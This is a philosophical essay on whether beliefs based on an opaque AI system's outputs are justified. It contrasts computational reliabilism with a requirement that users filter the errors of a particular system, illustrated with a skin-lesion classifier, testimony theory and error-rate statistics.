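# When is belief in an opaque machine's output justified? Demonstrated reliability and filters fitted to a system

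## The question and the ideas it rests on

People form many beliefs by reading a machine's output, and often nobody, including the machine's designers, can follow the steps that produced it. One of the newer problems in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, is when such beliefs are justified. One answer is that it is enough for tests or long use to have shown that the machine is right often enough. A stricter answer is that the believer must also be able to catch some of that particular machine's mistakes.

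Suppose a clinician uses a system that labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. She does not know how it produces the labels. Before the clinic bought it, testers ran it on 1,000 photographs of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy, and 950 of its labels were right. She has read that result. Today the system labels a new patient's lesion benign, and she believes it. Is her belief justified?

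A source's base rate, *b*, is the share of its unscreened outputs that are true. Doctors also use "base rate" for how common a disease is, which is a different quantity. On the test images *b* was 0.95, but it may be different for this clinic's patients.

### What makes a system opaque

Much of the debate uses a definition that Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". An element is relevant if it bears on whether the output is true. Humphreys also called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. He argued that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any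 person or group to reproduce.

Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on the person trying to understand it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, give the example of a person who knows the circuits of a processor and writes a program in machine code that prints a greeting. She can justify every step, so the program is not opaque to her, though it is to almost everyone else. They also distinguish having no access to the steps from having access but being unable to check them all. The clinician has no access to the lesion system's steps. If that system is a large neural network, its developer can print out every number in it but is still little better able to check the steps.

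Under this definition, one unknown relevant step is enough to make a process opaque. By that standard, the clinician's own eyesight is opaque to her, and so is a colleague's trained eye. Opacity alone can therefore hardly show that a belief is unjustified, unless most beliefs based on the senses are unjustified too. But it does mean that she cannot justify the label by going through the steps that led to it, so any justification has to come from somewhere else.

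### Truth, justification and knowledge

The label is true if the lesion is benign, regardless of anything about the clinician. Whether her belief is justified depends on how she came to hold it, or on what supports it. A justified belief can be false. If the system's general accuracy justifies belief in a label, then someone who believed one of the 50 wrong labels was just as justified as someone who believed one of the 950 right ones. Some readers will find that unwelcome, and filters appeal partly because they are meant to treat the two cases differently at least some of the time.

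Knowledge requires truth and, on most accounts, justification, but a justified true belief may still not be knowledge. Suppose the screen has frozen and still shows the previous patient's label, "benign", and the new lesion happens to be benign as well. The clinician's belief is true, and it is also justified if she has every reason to rely on the screen and no hint of the fault. Few people would say that she knows. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first well-known ones in 1963, and they have not agreed on what else knowledge requires. One candidate is safety. A belief is safe if, given how the person formed it, it could not easily have been false. The clinician's belief is not safe, because with a frozen screen it could very easily have been false.

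### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out the theory of justification behind the more permissive answer. He observed that the ways of forming beliefs people ordinarily count as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, produce error much of the time, while those they count as good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view is now known as process reliabilism.

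Justification of this kind comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because a long, close look is less often mistaken. Goldman gave no figure for how reliable a process must be, and thought the ordinary notion of justification is vague on this point, but the process need not be perfect. By a process he meant a *type*, a general way of turning inputs into beliefs, since only a type can be right 80% of the time. He admitted he could not say how broadly to define the type. For example, "believing this system's labels" and "believing what medical software displays" describe the same act by a clinician, but the two types may have very different success rates.

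The theory needs adjusting to fit machines, because Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, which excludes the lesion system. Durán and Formanek extended the theory by replacing Goldman's process with a reliable computer simulation, and called the result computational reliabilism.

The most important feature of Goldman's theory for the clinician is that a believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. He pointed to beliefs whose original evidence the believer has forgotten. If the evidence was good and memory has preserved the belief, it stays justified, even though the believer can't say why. Similarly, if nobody had ever run the test on 1,000 images, the system would have been exactly as accurate as it is now, and on the original theory a clinician who read its labels could have been exactly as justified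 in believing them.

Many philosophers doubt that reliable formation is sufficient to justify a belief. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz 2006) discusses a standard objection, the clairvoyance problem. Even if clairvoyance existed and were reliable, certain beliefs formed through it would strike people as unjustified. A person with such a power and no evidence that it works seems to be in no position to trust it.

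Reliability differs from *demonstrated* reliability, which is reliability supported by evidence, such as test results or a record of use. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, draw this distinction as one between external justification, where the process is in fact reliable, and internal justification, where the person has reasons to think so. An unreliable system can also have evidence in its favor. If the testers had chosen 1,000 unusually easy photographs, the clinician would have an impressive test result for a system that does poorly on her patients. Demonstrated reliability requires both that the system is reliable and that there is evidence of it.

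### Defeaters

Goldman saw that even his own theory needed more than reliability. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are inventions. He goes on believing the memories. These beliefs come from a reliable process, yet they no longer seem justified, because Jones is ignoring strong evidence against them. Goldman therefore added the condition that the person must have no other reliable process available that, if also used, would have led them to give up the belief.

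A *defeater* is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. It may count against the claim itself, as a biopsy report that contradicts today's label would, or against the source, as would a manufacturer's notice that last night's software update scrambled the labels. The notice is a defeater even if it is mistaken. A defeater can also lose its force, for example when the manufacturer withdraws the notice, so philosophers usually ask whether a person has an *undefeated* defeater.

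By "available", Goldman's condition means modest operations, such as recalling earlier evidence and thinking through its implications, and he excluded gathering new evidence. If the word also covered every check that the clinician might have learned to make on this system's labels, the condition would already amount to something like a filter. As it stands, a clinician who has never learned where the system goes wrong has nothing to recall, so she meets the condition because she knows less. A filter requirement would fill that gap.

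### Believing what one is told

Accepting a label on a screen is like taking a colleague's word, and philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies taking someone's word.

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the view, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer must have no undefeated defeater. Global reductionists look for reasons to trust testimony in general, while local reductionists look for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Reductionists mainly want to rule out gullibility, since without such a requirement a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger whom she had no particular reason to doubt. Critics answer that the requirement is too strict. Small children learn from their parents long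 before they could check their parents' record, and a traveller seems justified in following a stranger's directions to the hotel. The strict form is also a problem for the clinician. The machine's score of 950 out of 1,000 looks like the kind of positive reason a local reductionist wants, but she read about the test rather than watching it, so her reason to trust the machine rests on testimony.

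Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, with no prior evidence of reliability, so long as there is no undefeated defeater. The view goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and its best-known modern statement is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle. Its defenders often compare testimony with perception, arguing that people may rely on one another, as they rely on their eyes, without first proving reliability. Critics object that this default permits gullibility. In a case of Jennifer Lackey's, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report but still seems unjustified in believing it. Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, have responded that the hearer must watch for defeaters as well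 as lack them. It is also doubtful that the default extends to machines. According to Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, accepted theories commonly reject the idea that a speaking technology can testify.

Both sides therefore include a version of a filter. Elizabeth Fricker requires hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, and Graham's *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* links the default right to believe a speaker with the hearer's normal sensitivity to reasons for doubt. These filters are suited to people because they detect signs such as a hesitant tone, a fidgety manner or a story that contradicts itself. A one-word label on a screen has none of these signs, so a wrong label looks the same as a right one.

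### Two theses about the clinician

The permissive answer can now take an exact form. Call it the *reliability thesis*:

> When a person believes an output because an opaque system produced it, the belief is justified if the system is reliable for outputs of that kind in those conditions, tests or a record of use have demonstrated that reliability, and the person has no undefeated defeater.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes computational reliabilism in almost these terms, as the view that a user is justified in accepting an output if the system is "demonstrably reliable". The formal statement he then quotes from Durán and Formanek contains only the word "reliable", which shows how easily the two ideas are confused. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, makes the stronger claim that a belief in an algorithm's output is justified *if and only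 if* a reliable algorithm produced it. The reliability thesis needs only the "if". It also leaves open whether the believer must personally hold the evidence or the evidence need only exist. The clinician has read the test result, so she meets either requirement.

The *filter thesis* denies that this is enough:

Even when all those conditions hold, the belief is justified only if the person accepted the output through a reliable filter fitted to that system.

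A filter is a capacity or rule that accepts some outputs and rejects others to let fewer falsehoods through. A reliable filter rejects wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones, and does so regularly rather than by luck. Random rejection doesn't meet this condition. If the clinician had thrown out a random tenth of the test labels, she would have kept, on average, 855 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so 95% of the labels she kept would still be right. A filter is *fitted* to a system if it separates right from wrong outputs of that system well, in the version and setting in which the person uses it. A clinician who knew that this system tends to fail where hair covers the lesion, and who set such labels aside, would have the beginnings of a fitted filter.

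No author seems to have defended the filter thesis under that name. The closest recent work is probably *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), which argues that warranted reliance requires more than accuracy, and that the user must be able in practice to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. But someone who knew where the errors fall could sort good labels from bad without such access. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes a middle position. He treats demonstrated reliability as part of what makes some systems authorities, but argues that their outputs should join the user's other reasons instead of replacing them. The requirement that the filter fit one particular system is an inference from such work and from the literature on testimony, and it needs its own argument.

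The same requirement can also serve different purposes. As a condition on *justification*, it implies that the clinician without a filter should not hold her belief about the lesion, or at least that her belief falls short. As a condition on *knowledge*, it allows that her belief may be entirely justified, but implies that without a filter she would be right partly by luck, as she was with the frozen screen. As a condition on *responsible use*, it concerns what she does. She might be justified in believing that the lesion is benign, or even know it, and still act wrongly by sending the patient home without a second look, because a missed melanoma can kill. Schmidt and Blatt are mostly concerned with responsible use by people who must answer for the consequences of trusting a system. They argue that the moral stakes affect how reliable a process has to be to count as reliable.

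Only the filter thesis about justification contradicts the reliability thesis. A defender of demonstrated reliability can consistently accept that knowledge requires more than justification, and can also support a hospital rule that a dermatologist must recheck every label. Arguments for filters often start from the harm a wrong output would do. Such arguments may well show that the hospital should have this rule, but to show that the clinician's belief was unjustified, they would need a further premise linking what is safe to act on with what is reasonable to believe.

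## Demonstrated reliability as a justification for belief

The reliability thesis draws mainly on computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Formanek developed for scientists who rely on computer simulations. They were responding to the sceptical argument that scientists are not justified in believing most of their computed results, because justifying a result requires checking the steps that led to it and no human can check the steps of most scientific computations. Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can check these steps but deny that justification requires it.

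The definition has the same form as Goldman's. If a person S believes a claim p because of a process m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p is justified. The claim can be narrow, for instance that the Arctic will warm, or broad, for instance that a simulation's results are accurate enough for their intended use. For the clinician, m is the lesion system and p is the claim that this patient's lesion is benign. The definition does not require S to know anything about m.

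### Four sources of reliability

The definition does not help anyone identify reliable systems. For that, Durán and Formanek list four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They regard verification and validation as strong because these methods rest on mathematics. They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They do not say how to measure what each source adds. They had simulations in mind, which usually start from equations people wrote, so the list needs some adapting for a system that learned from photographs.

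Verification checks whether the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. In the clinician's case, it would catch a bug that swapped the two labels on the screen. It would not show that the labels are true, since a network can run as its designers intended and still have learned the wrong pattern. Validation compares results with the world, as the test on 1,000 biopsied lesions did. The engineering account that Durán and Formanek quote divides validation into three tasks: measuring accuracy against observations, extending that measurement to the conditions of intended use, and deciding whether the accuracy there is good enough. The clinician has read only the result of the first task, and doesn't know how the test photographs compare with those of her own patients or what accuracy the clinic needed.

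Robustness analysis compares several differently built models. If they agree on a result, it is less likely to be an artefact of one model's simplifications. Durán and Formanek describe a case in which Ajelli and colleagues ran two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One followed individuals through a detailed network of contacts, while the other divided the population into cells linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5–10% more of the population caught the disease, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly. The agreement therefore supports a belief about the epidemic's timing better than one about its size. The clinic could do something similar by running a few separately developed networks on the same photograph. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if the developers had all trained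 them on the same images, because the networks might then share the same mistakes.

A history of implementations is the record of what has worked and what has failed. Techniques that keep working stay in use, and their record gives some reason to trust a new system that uses them. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field can introduce errors when someone moves it to another. So years of success with chest X-rays would be weak evidence that a method works on skin lesions. A record of what later happened to patients whose lesions were labeled "benign" would be much better.

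Finally, experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results fall within the range they expect. Their role varies by field, and in climate science their judgement carries more weight than validation because data are scarce. For the lesion system, dermatologists decide which photographs are suitable for training, and they would probably notice if the system began classifying nearly every lesion as benign.

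All this evidence concerns the system in general, or systems like it. No amount of verification or expertise settles by itself how a general success rate bears on one patient's label.

### Reliability indicators for machine learning

Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, in *Beyond transparency*. His 2025 preprint required an algorithm to be reliable. The published chapter of 2026 requires this of an "algorithmic system", which includes the program and the people and practices around it. The theory now uses an open-ended family of *reliability indicators* instead of a fixed list of sources. Durán distinguishes types, which are categories of indicator, from tokens, which are particular instances of them. The test on 1,000 photographs, for example, is a token of the type he calls technical performance.

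One type of reliability indicator, technical performance, covers how developers gathered the data, chose the design, set the parameters, tested the program and dealt with errors. Another, computer-based scientific practice, covers how far the system draws on established concepts, theories and expertise. The last is the "social construction of reliability", Durán's term for the debates, replications and trials through which communities come to accept or reject a system's results. No indicator guarantees reliability, and the weight of each depends on the setting. Durán admits that he has no rule for what to do when indicators conflict.

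Durán insists that technical performance is not enough to justify belief. His main example is a system that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and reported a score of 0.954. Durán treats this score as accuracy of about 95%, but it is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the system on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. They took this as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a network merely memorises its training examples. Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing the system's labels anyway, because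 it uses facial measurements alone, with no connection to any theory or evidence about why people commit crimes or how societies decide what counts as a crime.

Most readers will agree that nobody should believe such labels, but a reliabilist will find it hard to explain why. If the labels really were right 95% of the time on new faces, beliefs based on them would come from a reliable process, however little criminology had gone into it. A better reliabilist reply is that the test was a poor guide to how the system would do in use. The photographs of the two groups might, for example, have differed in ways unrelated to crime. Durán himself doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of photographs, and he defines reliability as a propensity to produce truths across an appropriate range of cases. A track record can only be evidence of that propensity. The missing theory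 is then a warning that the measured accuracy may not last, rather than an extra condition on justification. Lesion labels are in a better position because a biopsy can settle whether they are true and pathologists have an independent account of what a melanoma is.

The social indicators matter partly because a user can misread an accurate output. Durán discusses a system, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted risk for patients with pneumonia and rated asthmatic patients as low risk, which was statistically correct. Doctors tended to assume that the prediction held for patients who all received the same care, but care differed with the patient's background. A doctor who concluded from the output that asthmatics needed less care would have formed a false belief.

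Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local clinicians. This disagreement shows that a hospital in Seoul could not trust Watson solely because it had worked well at a hospital in New York. It does not prove that Watson was wrong, since the local clinicians may have been.

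### A user who has never seen the evidence

Suppose a doctor who has never heard of the test on 1,000 photographs stands in for the clinician. He reads "benign" on the screen and believes it.

By the 2018 definition, his belief is justified as long as the system is in fact reliable. Yet Durán and Formanek also criticise Goldman's theory for requiring too little. They invoke the JJ-principle, which holds that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is justified. They waive the principle when a person moves from a reliable simulation to a belief in its result, because imposing it there would bring back the sceptical argument. But they apply it to the methods that are supposed to show reliability, so a researcher who thinks a verification procedure is reliable must be able to give reasons. Otherwise, they argue, a theory of justification could not explain why scientists bother with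 verification. Each method then needs support from another, and they acknowledge that they don't know where this chain ends.

Schmidt and Blatt therefore read computational reliabilism as a hybrid that requires both external and internal justification. For the locum, it matters a great deal who must have the internal justification, that is, the reasons for thinking the system reliable.

On the most natural reading of the 2018 text, whoever claims that the system is reliable must give reasons. The locum claims only that the lesion is benign, so on this reading his belief can be justified even though he could not properly assure the patient that the system is a good one. The definition published in 2026 also requires nothing of the user, but it adds that the people who built and maintain the system must have followed suitable indicators. If that condition is strict, it has an odd result. Two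 companies could sell identical programs, one developed with care and the other by luck, and only the first company's customers would have justified beliefs. Durán may mean only that good practice is how developers make systems reliable, in which case this result does not follow.

Schmidt and Blatt set a stricter standard. They want a theory that can guide responsible people, who need their own reasons for what they believe. Most users will have to get those reasons from someone else's testimony. By this standard, the locum's trust in the system isn't justified until he learns something in its favor.

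The clairvoyance problem supports the stricter view, because the locum looks rather like the clairvoyant who has no evidence that her power works. The testers' evidence doesn't help him much, just as the clairvoyant would seem no better placed to trust her power if a laboratory had secretly confirmed it. Most users are better placed than the clairvoyant, though. The locum presumably knows that hospitals seldom install untested diagnostic equipment, which gives him some reason to trust the output. Someone who downloads a free lesion app from an unknown developer lacks even that reason. Unlike the bare definition, the stricter view lets us distinguish these two people, as most of us would, even if the two systems are equally accurate.

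Even on the strict reading, a person needs only reasons to trust the system. The locum could get them by reading one page of test results and still be unable to tell a wrong label from a right one.

### Objections and replies

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) names three difficulties for the theory. Durán's 2026 chapter refers readers to Alvarado's critique without answering it, and his longer 2025 defence replies to Humphreys. Still, Durán's work contains material for a response to each.

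Alvarado calls one difficulty the challenge of "warrant transmission and reliability-crediting properties". Warrant is whatever entitles a person to a belief, and the difficulty is explaining how it gets from the indicators to the output. In the clinician's case, it is easy to see why a test on biopsied lesions supports trust in the labels, but harder to see what the development team's reputation contributes, since distinguished dermatologists can help build a bad system. Durán compares the matter with a microscope, whose reliability people credit to the optical laws behind its design, the observer's skill and a community able to judge what the observer reports. He declines to say what a reliability-conferring property is or how it works, so the comparison leaves the difficulty mostly unanswered. The safest course is to treat each indicator as evidence that counts to the extent that systems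 with it are right more often than systems without it, which someone would have to check.

Another challenge concerns "the indispensability of endogenous features", that is, features inside the machine. Computational reliabilism was meant to justify outputs without examining the system's inner workings. Durán's later indicators partly depart from this aim, because they include the choice of network design and the way developers build scientific concepts into the program. Schmidt and Blatt side with Alvarado, quoting his point that some basic information about the inner workings is needed to form an idea of "the sources and the nature of possible errors", and conclude that reliabilism cannot avoid every demand for transparency. This concession seems modest, because a person can know that a network shrinks every photograph to a small size, and so may lose fine detail, without being able to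 follow how it reaches a label.

The last challenge is "error-related opacity". When an opaque system goes wrong, it can be hard to find out why, or even to notice. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) comes closest to a reply, where it takes up an objection Humphreys made in 2020.

Humphreys argued that a system that is almost always right can make one mistake so bad that people should stop regarding it as reliable, even though its error rate has hardly changed. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán illustrates them with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed while converting a 64-bit number that was too large to fit in 16 bits. The software came from the Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

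Durán remarks that Humphreys gives no test for which errors are serious, and the objection depends on what "serious" means. If a serious error is one with terrible consequences, the objection is about stakes. If it is an absurd error, such as labelling a photograph of a shoe a benign lesion, it is evidence that the system has not learned what its testers thought it had. One such error can reasonably lower confidence far more than one failure in a thousand would suggest. A reliabilist can accept this, because the error is new evidence about how reliable the system is.

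Durán's reply sets out four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising the judgement that a system is reliable. These conditions correspond to different ways an error can arise.

Durán proposes distinguishing random errors from systematic ones by running the system again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, the error was random and the user may still regard the system as reliable. This test helps little with the lesion system. A trained image classifier ordinarily gives the same photograph the same label every time, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic.

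Other errors arise because conditions have changed. A face-recognition system that worked well before 2020 may fail on people wearing surgical masks. In such cases Durán recommends suspending judgement, rather than rejecting the system, until the old conditions return or the developers adapt it. On this view, if the clinic replaced its camera, the clinician would have to suspend judgement until someone had checked the system with the new camera.

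People sometimes rely on the wrong indicator of reliability, as Wu and Zhang did when they took a high test score to establish a claim about criminality. Under Durán's condition, a person may keep using an indicator unless a better one is available that would lead them to give up the belief. This is close to applying Goldman's condition on defeaters to the evidence for reliability.

The hardest errors come from things nobody thought to check. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. To address such errors, Durán gives extra weight to the social indicators, so that scrutiny by the relevant community can override the others. He says Kathryn's doctors should have checked the flag against her medical history. He concedes that checking every output would defeat the purpose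 of having the program, and reserves the practice, which he calls "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology", for critical cases.

The first three conditions concern when to keep trusting a system. They would not have helped Kathryn's doctor, who at the time had a reliable program, no sign of changed conditions and no better indicator. A habit of comparing the program's flags with something else, and rejecting those that did not fit, would have helped. This habit is very nearly a filter. Durán introduces it to protect confidence in the system as a whole, and does not make it a condition on each belief, but even so committed a defender of reliability needs it for the cases in which an error matters most.

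Alvarado's worry about hidden errors also remains. Durán assumes that the relevant community can recognise a serious error when one occurs. Everyone could see the rocket explode, but a melanoma labelled "benign" may look like a correct diagnosis for a year or more.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Goldman left the required success rate vague, and Durán specifies only "most of the time". If that phrase is taken literally, a system that labels lesions would count as reliable with 510 correct labels in 1,000. Schmidt and Blatt treat a majority of true beliefs as a minimum and argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes.

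They also want to separate kinds of error, since one overall figure can hide the errors that matter. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test lesions were malignant, and 30 of the system's 50 errors were malignant lesions labeled "benign". The system would then have labeled 910 lesions benign, 880 of them correctly. About 97% of its "benign" labels would be true, but it would have missed 30 of the 100 cancers.

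The argument for a moving threshold starts from a pair of well-known examples about a bank. On Friday afternoon you go to pay in a cheque, but the queue is long. You remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, so you drive home, planning to come back the next day. You are right about the opening hours. In one version, missing the deadline for paying in the cheque would cost you a small fine. In the other, it would be disastrous. Many people would say that you know the bank will be open in the first version but not in the second, where you ought to have checked whether the hours had changed. Your evidence is the same in both, so if the difference in knowledge is real, something else must explain it. The obvious candidate is what you stand to lose. Philosophers call the idea that knowledge can depend on the stakes *pragmatic encroachment*.

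Schmidt and Blatt conclude that when more is at stake, a higher share of the beliefs formed from a machine's output must be true for the process to count as reliable, and a person must give more thorough reasons for trusting it. Their example is a rescue robot, under development in the German project KIARA, that maps radiation for police and emergency services. A false belief about where the radiation is could endanger many people, so they require a very high rate of true beliefs, though they do not give a number.

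*Epistemic purists* reject the starting point. They hold that only matters bearing on the truth of a belief can affect whether it is justified, and that stakes affect what a person should do. A little decision theory shows how they can account for the clinician. Let *p* be the probability that the lesion is benign, *M* the harm of missing a melanoma and *B* the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Sending the patient home risks a harm of (1 − *p*) × *M*, and ordering a biopsy risks a harm of *p* × *B*. Sending the patient home is the better choice only if

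*p* > *M* / (*M* + *B*).

If a missed melanoma is 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, *p* has to exceed 0.99 to justify skipping the biopsy. If it is only nine times as bad, *p* has to exceed 0.9. With *p* at about 0.97, the clinician should order the biopsy in the first case but not the second. Her evidence about the lesion and the support it gives her belief are the same in both. Purists can treat the bank case the same way and say that when a mistake would be disastrous, you should check the hours, however good your memory of them is.

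Both views face difficulties. On the encroachment view, an archivist who uses the lesion system to sort old photographs could be justified in believing a label when a clinician with the same test result is not. The clinician could also gain a justification without learning anything new about the lesion, if the hospital announced that it would re-examine every patient next week. That seems wrong to many people. Purists must explain where the threshold for belief lies if stakes do not set it, and any particular figure looks arbitrary. They must also accept that someone can be justified in believing a lesion benign and yet have to act as if it might not be. Doctors do this whenever they order a test that they expect to come back negative, although it sounds strained when stated.

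Schmidt and Blatt name purism as the rival view but do not argue against it. They present their conclusions as conditional on some form of encroachment being right. The bank cases are also mainly about *knowledge*. Someone could agree that you don't know the bank will be open and still hold that your belief is justified. As it stands, the argument therefore supports a moving threshold for knowledge better than it supports one for justification.

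If the threshold for justification rises with the stakes, the filter thesis gains some support. When the stakes require a higher rate of correct labels than the system achieves, more testing does not help, because it does not make the labels more accurate. The clinician needs either a better system or a way to set doubtful labels aside. But when the stakes are low, or the system is good enough to meet the threshold, the argument gives her no reason to want a filter, so it cannot establish the filter thesis in general.

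### Justified beliefs and justified decisions

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, also think that high stakes call for something more, but not a higher success rate. They side with reliabilism about belief. In an example borrowed from Richard Feldman, a novice and an expert both identify a bird correctly, the novice by guessing and the expert by matching it against long experience. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though she could not explain how she does it. They think a well-trained image classifier is like the expert, in that nobody can explain exactly how it works but belief in its output can still be justified. They conclude that people who demand explanations on the grounds that opaque outputs cannot be justified are probably mistaken.

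Decisions about people also need moral justification, which Smart and colleagues say reliability cannot provide. The people affected must be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be answerable for it. They discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner who receives a high score cannot get the program to account for extenuating circumstances, because the score reflects how large groups of people have behaved. Even if the scores were right 99.9% of the time, a prisoner would be just as unable to contest one. They propose a moral "wrapper", a set of human procedures around the machine through which people can challenge its outputs and hold someone responsible.

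Their argument is strongest when it concerns decisions. They also sometimes claim that justification for moral *knowledge* cannot be reliabilist, which is harder to defend. "This lesion is benign" is a medical claim, and their argument doesn't show that the clinician is unjustified in believing it. "This patient can safely go without a biopsy" is closer to a decision, and the patient's right to object clearly matters there. The wrapper also differs from a filter. A patient's right to a second opinion protects her from a wrong label, but until she uses it, it gives the clinician no additional reason to believe the label.

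One of Smart and colleagues' cautions does apply to the belief itself. They warn that the population a system serves can drift away from its training data, and they recommend checking the fit at intervals. Dragonflies show how a change in conditions can make a reliable method fail. They find water by looking for polarised light, but oil polarises light more strongly than water does, so dragonflies land in oil and get stuck. If the clinic's patients have changed since the test on 1,000 photographs, the clinician's 95% may not apply to them.

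## From an error rate to a single output

The system scored 950 out of 1,000 on test photographs of other people's patients. To trust today's label because of that score, the clinician has to estimate how often the system errs in general, assume that her patients are like those in the test, and decide that the general rate applies to this photograph. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the other two are sound.

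### What the test count shows

Fifty errors in 1,000 is an error rate of 5%, but another 1,000 photographs from the same source would probably have produced a slightly different count. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate. If *p* is the observed error rate and *n* the number of trials, one standard version, the 95% Wilson interval, runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

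For 50 errors in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.8% to 6.5%. The 95% describes the method: if testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate, but any one interval either contains it or doesn't. Someone who trusts this interval is therefore already relying on a method's general success to justify a single result, much as the clinician does with a label.

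The interval widens quickly for smaller groups. Suppose again that the test included 100 malignant lesions and that the system missed 30 of them. The interval for the share of cancers it misses runs from about 22% to 40%, so the test measures that share much less precisely than the overall error rate.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If a system's true error rate is *e*, its chance of getting 300 cases right in a row is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. When *e* is 1%, that chance is about 0.049, or roughly one in twenty. No failures in 300 trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. After *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing an error rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials.

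These calculations assume that nobody used the test photographs to choose the system. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that, strictly speaking, a developer can use a test set only once. If the lesion system's developers tried 20 versions on the same 1,000 photographs and sold the one that scored highest, its 95% would probably overstate its accuracy, because it would have beaten the other versions partly by luck on those photographs.

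Someone must also find out independently which outputs were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a case of Vogel's in which a driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such matches she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank any other way. A clinic that counts every label as correct unless a patient complains is making nearly the same mistake. The test on biopsied lesions avoids this mistake, but many records of use do not.

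### Whether new patients are like the tested ones

The interval's validity also depends on the test photographs being a random sample from the population in which the clinic will use the system. Statisticians call the pattern of cases in a population its distribution, and a change in that pattern a *distribution shift*. Grote and colleagues explain that the usual guarantees no longer hold when a model is used on cases from a different distribution. A larger test does not help, because even a million photographs from a different population would only give a very narrow interval around the error rate for that population.

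Sometimes the world changes independently of the model. When the virus that causes Covid-19 mutated, for example, many early symptoms stopped being useful for predicting the disease. Using a model can also change the cases it receives, which Grote and colleagues call performativity. If family doctors began screening patients with the lesion system and referring only the doubtful ones, the clinic would see harder cases, and the system's accuracy there would probably fall.

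A model may also have learned something that was true only of its training data. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) describes a system, studied by DeGrave and colleagues, that detected Covid-19 in chest x-rays. Most of its apparent accuracy could have come from the lungs, but some came from differences between the two collections of x-rays that supplied its positive and negative examples, such as how much space appeared above the patient's shoulders. It tested very well on x-rays from those collections and less well on those from elsewhere. A hospital could not have detected this problem from the original score, because the shortcut also worked on the test images.

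### One label, several success rates

Suppose the testers took 900 of the lesion photographs with camera A and 100 with camera B. The system made 18 errors on the first group and 32 on the second.

| Photographs | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Camera B | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| Both | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Chance is a poor explanation for this gap, because the 95% intervals for the two error rates, about 1–3% and 24–42%, are far apart. If the clinic uses camera B, 95% confidence in today's label is not justified, even though the result the clinician read was accurate. With the same software, a clinic that used each camera for half its patients would get correct labels about 83% of the time.

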